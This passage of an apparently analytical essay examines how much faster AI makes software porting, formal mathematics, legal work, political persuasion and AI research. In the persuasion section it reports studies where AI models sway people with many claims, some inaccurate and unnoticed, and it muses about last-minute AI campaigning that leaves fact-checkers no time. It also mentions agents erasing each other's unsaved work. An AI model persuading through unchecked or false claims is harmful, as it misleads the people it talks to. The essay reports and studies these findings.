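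So we can infer little about current tools from the slowdown measured in 2025, and no experiment since has produced a good estimate. In METR's May 2026 survey, respondents thought AI made them three times as fast but made their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable (METR, 2026). METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of value, perhaps because they remembered how wrong the developers in the first trial had been. Speed would rise more than value if people used some of the saved time for work they would otherwise have thought not worth doing. The GitHub counts can't show this because they only cover what happens after someone has decided what to build.

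### The port of Bun

One project at Anthropic went far faster than any of these averages. Bun is a program that runs JavaScript code outside a web browser, and people download it more than 22 million times a month. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, had written it in Zig, a language in which programmers must free unused memory themselves. Mistakes in doing so kept causing crashes. The compiler for another language, Rust, catches many of these mistakes before the program runs.

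In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) describes how he used a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5 to translate all 535,496 lines into Rust in 11 days in May 2026. The work went as follows:

1. Sumner spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to express Zig's patterns in Rust, and Claude wrote the answers down as a guide.
2. He tried the guide on three files before using it on the other 1,445.
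3. Up to 64 copies of Claude translated the files. For each copy that wrote code, two others looked for faults in it.
4. The Rust compiler listed about 16,000 errors, and the copies divided the list among themselves.
5. They then repaired whatever made Bun's tests fail, until every test passed on all six supported platforms.

Sumner, who works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, guesses that three engineers who knew the program well would have needed about a year. That would make the port more than 30 times as fast. The tokens would have cost an outside customer around $165,000.

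Writing the code took only a small part of the time spent porting Bun to Rust. It took about two days, according to Gergely in *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, an issue of a newsletter for software engineers. Fixing the compiler errors took another 12 hours, getting the tests to run locally took about two days, and getting them to pass on the company's test servers took about three. Even if Claude had written all the code instantly, the port would have been only about 1.2 times as fast.

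According to Anthropic (2026), AI suits this kind of work because thousands of files can be translated in parallel, the old program specifies exactly what the new one must do, and an agent can run the tests to check whether it has succeeded without a person having to judge. Bun's tests contain over a million individual checks, and they work on both versions because they are written in a third language, TypeScript. Where no such tests exist, the new program can be checked against the old one. Mike Krieger, also at Anthropic, ported a Python program to 165,000 lines of TypeScript over a weekend by running both versions through seven realistic tasks and treating every difference as a bug.

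The port also avoided most of the stages at which Demirer and colleagues found that the gains shrank, because nobody had to work out what Bun should do and it already had users. Gergely adds that such a port takes an engineer who knows the code very well, so even this project depended on scarce human knowledge.

Liu (2026), a programmer, objected that tests cover only behaviour someone thought to test, and that no human had read the whole new program. The port partly supports his objection, because Sumner's team found 19 new faults after every test had passed. One came from a line that looks nearly the same in both languages. Zig always runs it, but Rust drops it from the finished version, so a feature that reloads web pages worked for the developers and broke for users. The team has fixed all 19 faults, and the new version also removes 128 bugs from the old one.

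Releasing the new code took longer than writing it. Sumner merged it on 14 May, and Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code began using it in June. On 19 July, more than nine weeks after the merge, ordinary users could still get it only as a test version, according to the programmer and blogger Simon Willison (2026). In the meantime, the team had run 11 rounds of AI security review and fed the program billions of random inputs.

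### Waiting for the tools

Programming tools were built for people, and some are too slow for an agent. Compiling Bun's Rust code takes minutes, so Sumner forbade the agents to compile while they were translating and ran the compiler for all of them afterwards. Krieger's agents could compile after every change because the TypeScript compiler checks a piece of code in seconds. Some of Bun's tests take more than a minute each. A single slow search command could block the disk for several minutes and hold up every agent on the machine.

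The agents also got in each other's way. About two minutes into the first full run, one agent used a command that sets unfinished work aside, another brought the work back, and then an agent ran a command that erases unsaved changes. These commands are harmless when one programmer has a folder to himself, but dozens of agents were sharing this one. Sumner had to ban the commands and divide the agents among four copies of the project.

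By Amdahl's law, delays such as compiling and testing matter more the faster the programmer is. Suppose a person needs 36 minutes to write a repair, an AI system needs one, and compiling and testing it takes four minutes for either. Making the compiling and testing tools ten times as fast would cut the person's total time from 40 minutes to 36.4, and the AI system's from 5 minutes to 1.4.

| Who writes the repair | Total with slow tools | Total with fast tools | Gain from faster tools |
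|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 40 minutes | 36.4 minutes | 1.1 times |
| AI system | 5 minutes | 1.4 minutes | 3.6 times |

Faster tools are hardly worth the effort for a company whose engineers write code by hand, but once AI writes the code, they are worth more than a faster model. Even an infinitely fast model would only cut the five minutes to four.

People can do much more about a slow compiler than about slow cells. Krieger started his port because building the Python version took about eight minutes for each type of computer, and the new version builds in two seconds. A few waits are harder to remove, such as a test for a slow memory leak, which has to run long enough for the memory to leak.

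### Mathematics

Mathematicians can find out whether a theorem is true without users or equipment. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented solutions to, or substantial progress on, ten problems that had been open for at least ten years. The results include new limits on how densely spheres can be packed in high dimensions. According to OpenAI's announcement, quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, an early version of GPT-6 Astra found the arguments, people used the same model to turn them into manuscripts, and the model then translated each argument into Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check.

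According to the announcement, finding the solutions cost roughly $2,000 in tokens. As quoted, this seems to be the total for all ten, but Willison (2026) takes it as the cost of each. Either would be very cheap for a problem that specialists had been stuck on for a decade. Willison also points out that OpenAI hasn't said how many other problems it spent similar amounts on without finding a solution. Without that number, we can't work out a success rate, let alone how much faster mathematics as a whole is advancing.

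Other mathematicians have begun to build on such work. In May, an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture by Paul Erdős about how often the same distance can occur among points in a plane, and OpenAI says the disproof has already led to further results. Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026) suggests that progress in mathematics could also speed up medicine and engineering. That will be true for projects delayed by the lack of a theorem, but other things delayed the drug trials and factories described in earlier sections.

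### What Lean guarantees

To prove a theorem in Lean, an author writes the definitions, the statement and every step of the argument in code. A small program called the kernel then checks that each step follows from the axioms or from something already proved. Authors can mark a gap with the word "sorry" and fill it in later. Quartz (2026) reports that OpenAI's ten proofs, which accompany a 249-page manuscript, contain no such gaps.

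An older proof about packing spheres shows how much work this can save. In 1998 the mathematician Thomas Hales announced a proof of Kepler's conjecture, which says that no arrangement of equal spheres is denser than the way grocers stack oranges. Twelve referees worked on it for about four years and reported that they were 99% certain it was correct but couldn't check everything. Hales then organised a formal proof using other programs of the same kind, and his team finished it in 2014, after more than a decade. OpenAI released its formal proofs together with the results, so here AI has sped up the checking as well as the writing. He and colleagues' company managed to speed up both only by lowering its standards of human review.

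If the kernel accepts a proof that adds no extra axioms, the formal statement is almost certainly a theorem. People still have to check that it is the theorem they wanted. In Lean's natural numbers, for example, 2 − 3 equals 0, so a formula copied from a paper can mean something different from what its author intended. This check takes an expert, who only has to read the definitions and the statement, which are usually far shorter than the proof.

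Lean also doesn't check whether a result is new. In October 2025 an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists these problems, replied that the model had found solutions already published in papers he hadn't known about. Finding those papers was still useful.

Proofs without a formal version depend entirely on referees to check them. In *Our First Proof submissions*, OpenAI (2026) described its attempts at ten research problems set by leading mathematicians and acknowledged that correctness was hard to establish without expert review. The company at first thought its solution to the second problem was probably right, but changed its mind after experts commented on it. It considered at least five of the others likely to be correct.

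In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts at once. At 20 hours each, one referee would need about 14,400 hours to check them all, or more than seven years of full-time work. Manuscripts with a complete Lean proof would take much less time to check, so the total depends largely on how many have one.

### Is checking the new bottleneck?

*Some Simple Economics of AGI*, a paper from February 2026, makes the general argument that once AI can produce work at almost no cost, people's capacity to verify it becomes the scarce input. In the simplest case,

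correct results per hour of checking = share of drafts that are correct / hours needed to check one

If a quarter of all drafts are correct and each takes two hours to check, people get one correct result for every eight hours of checking, however many drafts an AI system produces. If three quarters are correct, they need less than three hours. So more accurate AI eases the checking bottleneck even when nobody checks any faster, and many poor drafts make it worse.

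His and his colleagues' company fits this argument well. One reply is that computers can also check work, if someone can define exactly what counts as correct.

| Question | What a computer can check | What people still have to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Is this proof valid? | Every step, in Lean | Whether the formal statement is the right one |
| Does the new program behave like the old one? | Every case in the tests | Cases that nobody thought to test |
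| Is this new feature correct? | Whatever the developers specified | Whether they specified the right thing |
| Will people want this app? | Very little | Users decide over weeks or months |

Faster AI can bring enormous gains in mathematics and in porting existing software, where verification mostly takes computing time. I expect smaller gains for most new software, because writing an exact specification may take as much thought as writing the program used to.

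AI reviewers could help with cases in between, and Sumner's way of using them seems sensible. He showed the reviewing copies of Claude only the changed code, without the writer's reasoning, and told them to assume the code was wrong. They caught serious bugs in code that compiled and looked plausible. But two copies of one model are likely to miss some of the same bugs.

The last row of the table is the hardest to automate. Demirer and colleagues can't tell whether the new apps had so few users because they were poor or because people need time to discover them. Better AI could fix poor quality, but if discovery is the problem, developers would still compete for the same hours of people's attention.

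## How much does speed help in law and persuasion?

Lawyers and campaigners work almost entirely with words, and an AI system can write a court brief or a campaign message within minutes. But judges and voters still have to read what it writes, and they read no faster than before. Faster writing has so far saved lawyers a good deal of work without making lawsuits noticeably shorter. In persuasion, it has given AI an advantage over even very skilled people, at least while the person being persuaded keeps reading.

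### The lawyer's time

Several randomised trials have measured how much AI helps with legal work. In the first (Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz, *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*), law students using GPT-4 worked much faster, but the quality of their work improved only slightly and unevenly.

*AI-Powered Lawyering* (Schwarcz and colleagues, 2026) tested two newer kinds of tool on 127 law students, a number reported in Law360's *Newer AI Chatbots May Improve Law Student Performance*. The students did six realistic tasks and were randomly assigned OpenAI's early reasoning model o1-preview, no AI, or Vincent AI, a program that looks up legal sources before it answers. Both tools made the work significantly faster, and its quality was considerably better on four of the six tasks, according to Law Quadrangle (2025), the University of Michigan's law magazine.

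AI World's *Legal AI past the productivity question* (2026) reports that productivity, measured as quality per minute of work, rose by 38% to 140% on five of the tasks. If quality had stayed the same, students would have finished in 28% to 58% less time, but quality also rose, so they saved less time than that. Students with Vincent AI made up facts and cases about as rarely as those without AI, whereas o1-preview introduced new errors of this kind.

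A trial from April 2026 tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro with about 100 students at the University of Minnesota. According to the blog Midwest Frontier AI, it compared students who used AI from the start with those who could use it only to edit their finished work. Law360's *In Study, AI Helped Law Students Without Hurting Reasoning* reports that AI raised overall performance by nearly 60% on four tasks, including summarising the law in a memo. All three trials tested students on set exercises, so practising lawyers may gain more or less.

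Clients benefit directly from these gains when they are mostly waiting for the lawyer's work, as with a contract or a piece of advice. In a lawsuit, that work is a small part of the wait. Suppose a lawyer spends 300 hours on a case that lasts three years. If AI halves the lawyer's hours, the client saves the fees for 150 hours. Even if all those hours had held up the case, it would end less than four weeks sooner.

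### The case's time

The table gives rough recent figures for American federal courts and agencies. The figure for regulations comes from 16 rules that the Government Accountability Office examined in 2009. The quickest took about a year and the slowest nearly 14.

| Procedure | Typical length | Time the rules allow |
|---|---|---|
| Civil case, most of which end without a trial | Under a year | 21 days to answer the complaint, 30 to answer a request for documents |
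| Civil case that goes to trial | About three years | The same, plus whatever schedule the judge sets |
| Appeal | 9 to 10 months | Usually 30 days to give notice of the appeal, then 40, 30 and 21 for the three main briefs |
| Regulation | About four years | Usually 60 days for public comment, up to 90 for White House review, 30 or 60 before it takes effect |

Most of these periods are upper limits. A defendant may answer a complaint on the first day, but the plaintiff can't force him to, and the side that expects to lose often prefers to wait. But an agency normally has to wait out the public comment period and the last 30 or 60 days before a regulation takes effect, even if it has nothing left to do.

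The four periods for an appeal add up to 121 days, or about four months. If AI wrote every brief instantly and both sides filed immediately, an appeal that now takes nine and a half months might take five and a half. But judges who are already working at full capacity would not decide more appeals per year, so briefs that arrived four months sooner would wait about four months longer.

AI may have more room to speed up regulation. Even at full length, the periods in the table add up to only seven months out of four years. Agencies spend much of the rest on analysis, drafting, reaching agreement among officials and answering public comments, and AI could help with most of that. But AI also makes comments easier to write, so agencies may have more of them to answer.

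### More lawsuits, the same judges

People without lawyers used to find it very hard to write a complaint that a federal court would accept. *Access to Justice in the Age of AI* (Shah and Levy, 2026) examines more than 4.5 million federal civil cases, excluding those from prisoners. For almost two decades, people without lawyers brought or defended about 11% of these cases. The share reached 16.8% in fiscal year 2025.

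| Fiscal year | Cases with a party who had no lawyer |
|---|---|
| Average, 2005 to 2022 | 23,210 |
| 2023 | 27,370 |
| 2024 | 31,478 |
| 2025 | 41,490 |

eDiscovery Today's *Spike in Pro Se Filings* (2026) gives a newer count from the same researchers of 29,323 for 2026 as of May. If that covers the first eight months of the fiscal year, the full year would bring about 44,000.

Shah and Levy can't prove that AI caused the increase, since everyone got access to chatbots at the same time. But the timing fits, and filings rose sharply in areas such as civil rights and consumer credit, where much of the work is writing a clear account of what happened, and hardly at all in patent law. The researchers also ran an AI-text detector on 200 complaints from each year. It flagged one of the 800 from before 2023, 10.5% of those from 2025 and 18% of those from early 2026. State courts, which handle over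 90% of American civil cases, may be seeing more AI use. According to KQED's *AI Is Drafting More Bay Area Lawsuits, Especially for People Without Lawyers*, Stanford researchers found signs of it in more than a third of this year's civil suits in two California counties, not counting debt collection.

The extra cases have not slowed the federal courts down so far. About the same share of cases without lawyers ends within 180 days of filing as before the pandemic. But the number of open cases grows even when each one takes as long as before. In a steady state,

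open cases = cases filed per year × average length in years

so 1.8 times as many filings mean 1.8 times as many open cases. Each case also contains more paper. By the second quarter of 2025, a case without a lawyer produced 23.3 entries in the court's records in its first 180 days, up from 16.9. Cases in which both sides had lawyers went from 18.2 to 22.5, presumably because lawyers use AI too. Congress decides how many federal judges there are, and according to Shah and Levy, current guidance doesn't let them draft opinions with AI. In the chip factories described earlier, waiting times rose steeply as the machines approached full capacity, and courts could reach that point without much warning.

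Plaintiffs' chances have barely changed. Among cases brought without lawyers that ended within 180 days, judges dismissed about 60% before AI and 63% afterwards, and clear wins stayed below 1%. *The New Pro Se* (Cohen-Sasson, 2026) looked for signs of AI in the complaints and found that AI-flagged complaints cite more law and come disproportionately from first-time plaintiffs. It also found that courts dismissed 61.1% of the flagged complaints, compared with 53.6% of the others. This doesn't show that AI made the complaints worse, because people with weak cases may be more likely to use a chatbot after lawyers have refused them.

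Plaintiffs' odds did not change, but with many more cases, more people got something. Quick settlements rose from about 390 a quarter to over 900. Some of these plaintiffs probably had good claims they could not have brought before, while some defendants may have paid only because settling was cheaper than fighting.

### Invented citations

AI also creates work for courts by making up legal authorities. The researcher Damien Charlotin keeps a database of cases in which a court noticed such errors. It lists 574 American cases for the first half of 2026, more than the 526 for all of 2025, according to Legal Reader's *AI “Hallucinations” Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings*. Of 3,609 documented errors that the company LawDistrict analysed, 53% were citations of cases that don't exist. Most of the others misdescribed a real case or attributed false quotations to a judge. People without lawyers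 made the errors in 60% of the American cases, but professionals make them too.

Federal district courts receive about 300,000 new civil suits a year, according to ABA Journal's *With support from AI, more pro se cases hit court dockets*. Even if all 574 cases had been in those courts, they would amount to about one for every 260 new suits. The true number is higher because courts don't notice every error. As in software, writing has become faster than checking, and honest filings also become more expensive because the judge and the other side now have reason to look up every citation.

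Australian courts have similar problems. Hindustan Times' *Why using chatbot as your lawyer is risky move* counts 295 cases of problematic AI use there, 81% involving people without lawyers. Many of the new claims in the Federal Court are appeals by people who have already lost in a lower court or tribunal. The Fair Work Commission, an employment tribunal, ordered a former supermarket employee to pay 1,230 Australian dollars in costs because he had relied on AI-generated arguments for a claim he should have known was hopeless.

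Unlike courts, public offices have no judge to dismiss weak complaints. TechRadar's *‘Everyone’s got a free lawyer’* describes British councils struggling with AI-written complaints, including one about 200 pages long. Before chatbots, the effort of writing a complaint discouraged people from sending trivial ones. Some authorities are considering word limits and fixed forms, which would bring back a little of that effort.

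### Why some of the delay is deliberate

Lawmakers could shorten the deadlines now that drafting takes less time, but the deadlines aren't only for drafting. People who are being sued need time to find out about the suit, look for documents, talk to witnesses and decide whether to settle, and a chatbot can't do most of this for them. The right to reply also improves decisions, because nobody has a stronger motive than the other side to find the mistakes in an argument. Opposing lawyers often discover invented citations when they check a filing.

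A comment period also gives people time to learn about a proposed regulation and respond. A trade association with an AI system might respond within an hour, but a small business owner may need weeks to hear that the proposal exists. If agencies cut the period to a few days because comments are now quick to write, they would hear mainly from people who were already watching. Several judges decide an appeal together for a related reason. They have to persuade one another, and a week of thought is useful if it changes a judge's mind.

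Delay also does harm. A tenant whose flat has no heating can't wait three years for a judgment, and a rich opponent can use every deadline to wear the other side down. Much of the waiting in the table comes from a shortage of judges and officials rather than from the right to be heard. Shah and Levy suggest sending simple cases to magistrate judges or a special fast procedure, or letting judges use AI themselves. These reforms would shorten the queue without reducing anyone's time to reply.

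### An AI arbitrator

The procedure itself is easier to change in arbitration, where the parties agree to let a private decision-maker settle their dispute. In November 2025, the American Arbitration Association launched an AI arbitrator for two-party construction disputes that can be decided on documents alone, without hearings or questioning witnesses (*AAA-ICDR® AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases*, 2025). The AI analyses both sides' submissions and drafts a decision, called an award. A human arbitrator then reviews the draft, changes it as needed and issues it.

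Before the launch, the American Arbitration Association (2025) claimed that this would save 20% to 25% of the time and at least 35% of the cost. A case would then be at most 1.33 times as fast. The AI presumably needs only minutes for its draft, so the remaining 75% to 80% of the time must mostly go to the parties' own work and the human review. An even faster model would therefore hardly help.

The association has had little chance to test these figures. By March 2026 the AI arbitrator had not issued any awards, according to *The AI Arbitrator* (2026), an article by the law firm Quinn Emanuel. One likely reason is that both parties have to opt in, as Dominic Sinnott of the law firm Gowling WLG explains. Once a dispute has begun, the side that owes money has little reason to agree to a quicker decision. Companies could agree in advance by writing the AI arbitrator into their contracts, but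 disputes under those contracts may not arise for years. The association planned to extend the service to other types of case later in 2026.

### AI against professional persuaders

Speed counts for more in ordinary conversation, where people don't have 21 days to reply. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults chat with one of 19 language models, which tried to persuade them on one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after a chat that lasted nine minutes on average. A version of GPT-4o from March 2025 moved opinions by 11.8 points compared with a control group. Conversation was also more persuasive than a 200-word message, by 41% for GPT-4o and 52% for the larger GPT-4.5.

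That study didn't compare AI with people, but *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) did, in four experiments with 6,923 participants and newer models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. Participants weren't told whether they were talking to a person or an AI. The best human persuaders could win up to £1,000. The debaters had all reached at least the semi-final of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the issues themselves and prepared for about eight hours.

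| Human persuaders | Points they moved opinion, compared with control | AI's lead over them, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| The best tenth from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coaching gave 43 of the debaters another eight hours with a tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. They improved by about one point, which could be due to chance.

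In the last experiment, participants talked to either Claude Opus 4.6 or a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for Save the Children for years, and could then give the charity any part of a real £1 bonus. Compared with a neutral chat, the AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence and the canvassers by 6.6 pence.

### Why speed helps in a conversation

The debaters wrote 54 words per reply on average and took about 95 seconds. The AI wrote 294 words and started in less than a second. To find out whether these differences explained the AI's lead, Hackenburg and colleagues limited it to about 55 words every 92 seconds. Its lead over the coached debaters then disappeared, with a margin of error of about 1.7 points either way. The experiment changed the length of the replies and the delay together, so it can't show which matters more.

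A participant who reads 240 words a minute needs 14 seconds to read a debater's reply and 74 seconds to read the AI's. Counting the wait for each reply, the participant gets about 30 words a minute from the debater and nearly 240 from the AI. The participant's reading speed already limits the AI, so a model that wrote ten times as fast would save less than a second per reply.

The researchers think the extra words help mainly because they contain more claims. The AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation at full speed and 12 when slowed down. Across all the human and AI groups in the first two experiments, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness. A randomised comparison in the earlier study supports this explanation: telling a model to focus on facts and evidence made it 27% more persuasive than just telling it to be persuasive. Tailoring arguments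 to the individual added less than one point.

The number of claims can't be the whole explanation, though. Judging by the published figures, the coached debaters made only about four or five claims per conversation, yet they did as well as the slowed-down AI, which made 12. Each claim a person makes may be more persuasive, perhaps because people choose their claims better.

Making many claims can persuade people even when some of the claims are wrong. In the 2025 study, fact-checking rated 81% of the models' claims as accurate, but the accuracy of the March 2025 version of GPT-4o fell from 78% to 62% when it was told to concentrate on facts and evidence. The errors don't seem to be what persuades people, because a model that the researchers told to invent information was no more persuasive. But people didn't notice the errors either. In the 2026 study, the share of false claims had almost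 no connection with whether participants felt their partner had made things up. Checking a claim takes much longer than reading it, and the next one usually arrives within half a minute.

### A million conversations at once

A full conversation in the attitude experiments took about 14 minutes, mostly because the participant had to read and type. AI can't make each conversation much shorter, but it can hold many at once. For a million conversations, 1,000 canvassers working 40 hours a week would need almost six weeks, even without pauses between conversations. AI with enough computing power could hold them all in about 14 minutes, if a million people were willing to talk to it at the same time.

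The participants in these experiments had signed up and were paid for their time, but most people a campaign contacts would not stay for a whole conversation. If one in a hundred did, a shift of 13 points among them would average 0.13 points across everyone contacted. Reaching more people may therefore matter more than persuading each of them better. The human persuaders in the study were also strangers, and a friend or family doctor, whom people trust more, might do better with fewer words. Earlier research that Hackenburg and colleagues cite found that labelling a message as AI-written did not make it less persuasive, but people could still decide not to open it.

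Rival campaigns can also use the same models. In the experiments, only one side argued its case, but a voter might hear 37 claims for a policy on Monday and 37 against it on Tuesday. As in a trading race, much of the advantage would go to whichever side got the better system first, and the two sides' efforts might largely cancel out once both had it.

The effects also fade. In the 2025 study, 36% to 42% of the shift remained after a month. Five to ten months after the conversations in the 2026 attitude experiments, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. The effect on donations was undetectable after four and a half months. If 40% of an effect survived each month, almost none would be left after ten, so opinions seem to revert quickly at first and then more slowly. Repeated conversations might sustain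 the effect, but nobody has tested that yet.

An election takes place on a fixed date, however quickly a campaign writes. Because the effects of persuasion fade, a conversation with a voter in the last week should matter much more than one months earlier. A campaign with human canvassers has to start that early to reach everyone, and by election day many of the people it spoke to first will have returned to their earlier views. With AI, it could hold nearly all its conversations in the final days, when its opponents would have little time to answer and fact-checkers little time to check its claims.

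## Is AI research itself limited by physical processes?

AI companies use AI to build better AI. A better model helps researchers work faster, so the next model arrives sooner, and gains in speed could compound in a way they can't in law or persuasion. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good concluded that once a machine could design better machines, there would "unquestionably be an intelligence explosion". *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) argues that automating AI research could cause such an explosion through better software alone, if the feedback is strong enough to overcome diminishing returns.

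AI researchers have to train models to find out whether their ideas work, and a training run occupies chips for anywhere from an hour to several months. The research would face few delays if it consisted only of reasoning and writing code.

### The research cycle

Suppose a researcher has an idea for making training cheaper. She writes the code, trains one small model with the change and one without it, and compares the results. If the change helps, she tries it on a larger model, because some improvements work only in small models. A small test may take an hour and a large one may take weeks, and training a leading model usually takes months.

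Suppose that in each research cycle, developing the idea, writing the code and analyzing the results take six days, and the training experiment takes four. If an AI system does the six days of work ten times as fast, a cycle takes 4.6 days instead of ten. But the team then starts experiments more than twice as often, so it needs more than twice as many chips. If its chips were already busy around the clock, faster thinking would only lengthen the queue for them, unless it also led to experiments that were better or needed less computing.

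Experiments use most of the computing power in AI research. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an Epoch AI estimate that OpenAI used about 90% of its R&D computing power for experiments in 2024 and 10% for the final training of models.

The wait in AI experiments is for computing resources rather than natural processes, so a researcher who finds a more efficient way to train models also shortens the next experiment. Extra chips, however, have to come from the slow factories described earlier.

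An improvement also can't speed up research until the company has trained a model with it, tested the model and given it to its researchers. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models the speed of the self-improvement loop as depending on this delay, the gain from each improvement and how much harder further improvements become. If each pass made research 20% faster, research would be 1.44 times as fast after a year with two passes, and nearly nine times as fast after a year with twelve.

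### What Anthropic has measured

Anthropic has published several self-reported figures on how much AI speeds up the company's research. The first three rows of the table come from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, and the last comes from the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, the report released with the model in September 2026.

| What Anthropic measured | Result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
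| Speeding up a small training program, April 2026 | About 52 times as fast | Depends on how slow the program was at the start |
| Code merged per engineer per day, second quarter of 2026 | 8 times the 2024 level | Counts lines, not their value |
| Researchers' own estimate of their output, March 2026 | 4 times as much as without AI | People tend to overestimate this |
| Overall progress, September 2026 | No sustained doubling attributable to AI | Hard to separate AI from other causes |

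The figure in the first row comes from a test in which Anthropic gives each new model a program that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the program run as fast as possible while still passing the same checks. Claude Opus 4 made it about three times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. Anthropic warns that these results don't measure speed-ups of real training. Engineers have presumably already removed most of the waste from the code that trains a leading model, and Cunningham and colleagues point out that code running at 50% efficiency can at most become twice as fast.

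Claude wrote more than 80% of the code Anthropic merged in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. As a result, human review has become a bottleneck, much as it did at the software firm described earlier. Employees also have far more ideas than the company can pursue.

Choosing among those ideas is harder to automate. Anthropic collected 129 moments when a researcher had gone off course and asked its models what to do next. A copy of Claude that could see how the work had turned out rated Mythos Preview's suggestion better than the researcher's 64% of the time, compared with 51% for the best model of November 2025. But Anthropic had picked these moments because the researcher's choice left room for improvement. At 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, the same judge rated the models' suggestions better only about 20% of the time.

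*If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, quotes Anthropic's estimate that doubling overall progress would take roughly a 40-fold increase in researchers' productivity, about ten times the gain the company had observed. Redwood guesses that making researchers' work five times as fast would be enough. Although the two figures are far apart, by Amdahl's law they imply similar shares of labour in the research cycle. A 40-fold speed-up doubles the pace if labour takes up 51% of the time, and a fivefold one does so if it takes up 62.5%. Nobody has measured labour's share precisely enough to distinguish between these two values.

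More recent figures are available only second-hand, from the website Globaia. It reports that METR examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff between August and October 2026. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3. It attributed about 80% of the speed-up to AI, so AI alone would have made progress roughly 1.7 to 1.8 times as fast. This is compatible with Anthropic's finding of no sustained doubling, but suggests that the company was getting close to one, at least on the kind of task where AI does best.

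Faster progress can have other causes. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that growth in its capabilities index accelerated by 90% in April 2024. Claude was still writing very little of Anthropic's code then. Epoch AI notes that the acceleration roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models.

### Can research labour replace computing power?

If companies could run millions of AI researchers but had no extra chips for experiments, progress would depend on the elasticity of substitution between labour and computing power. If the elasticity is above one, enough extra labour can make up for the lack of chips, but if it is below one, progress reaches a ceiling however much labour a company adds.

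Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate this elasticity from staffing and computing at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. When computing gets cheaper relative to salaries, companies use more of it per employee, and the size of that change shows how easily computing and employees can replace each other. Whitfill and Wu tried two versions of this calculation and got opposite answers.

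| What research needs besides people | What happened to its price relative to salaries | Estimated elasticity |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power of any kind | Fell sharply | 2.58 |
| Experiments close in size to the company's largest models | Rose | −0.10 |

Salaries made up a shrinking share of spending in both versions of the estimate. When computing power gets cheaper and companies spend a larger share of their money on it, they are apparently using it in place of people. An elasticity of 2.58 means that if the price of computing halves relative to salaries, companies use about six times as much of it per employee. But the largest models grew so quickly that an experiment near their size became more expensive, even though each unit of computing got cheaper. If companies spend a larger share on these experiments even as their price rises, they probably can't replace them with people. The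 estimate of −0.10 is impossible in theory but statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra large experiments.

Whitfill and Wu consider an explosion driven by software alone plausible if the elasticity is above one. If it is below one, such an explosion would require φ, the parameter in Jones's model that describes whether ideas get easier or harder to find, to exceed 1. Even a fixed number of human researchers could then set off an explosion, which they find fairly implausible.

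The data are too weak to settle which version is right. There are only 27 observations, one per company and year. Whitfill and Wu also assumed that research always used one third as much computing as training, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's experiments that year used nine times as much computing as its final training runs. The two estimates define the categories differently, and a wrong ratio would not matter if the true ratio had stayed constant. But if it changed over the decade, the estimate for large experiments could be badly wrong.

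Tom Davidson had responded to the bottleneck argument a few months earlier, in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). Researchers at Epoch AI had pointed out that the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital in American manufacturing is about 0.7. If AI research were similar, and labour and computing were equally important, unlimited labour could speed up progress only about sixfold. The limit is 2^(−1/θ), where θ is the parameter from Jones's model that describes the strength of bottlenecks.

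| Elasticity | θ | Greatest possible speed-up with fixed computing power |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −1 | 2 times |
| 0.71 | −0.4 | 6 times |
| 0.83 | −0.2 | 32 times |
| 0.91 | −0.1 | 1,024 times |
| 1 | 0 | No limit |

Davidson thinks θ for AI research probably lies between −0.2 and 0. He argues that abundant labour would let companies get much more out of the same chips. Researchers could run smaller experiments and extrapolate the results to large models, design experiments better, and stop unpromising ones early. If algorithms became twice as efficient, the same chips could also run twice as many experiments at a given level of capability, whereas a washing machine manufacturer has no comparable way to get more out of its equipment.

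A sceptic could answer that only experiments near the size of the largest models matter, and that better algorithms don't increase their number because the largest models also grow more capable. Davidson replies that the world can run far fewer such experiments than ten years ago, because the largest training runs have grown faster than the total supply of AI chips. He argues that if large experiments were the bottleneck, algorithmic progress should have slowed, and it hasn't. This is a good argument, though companies also hired many more researchers over those years, which may have hidden some of the effect.

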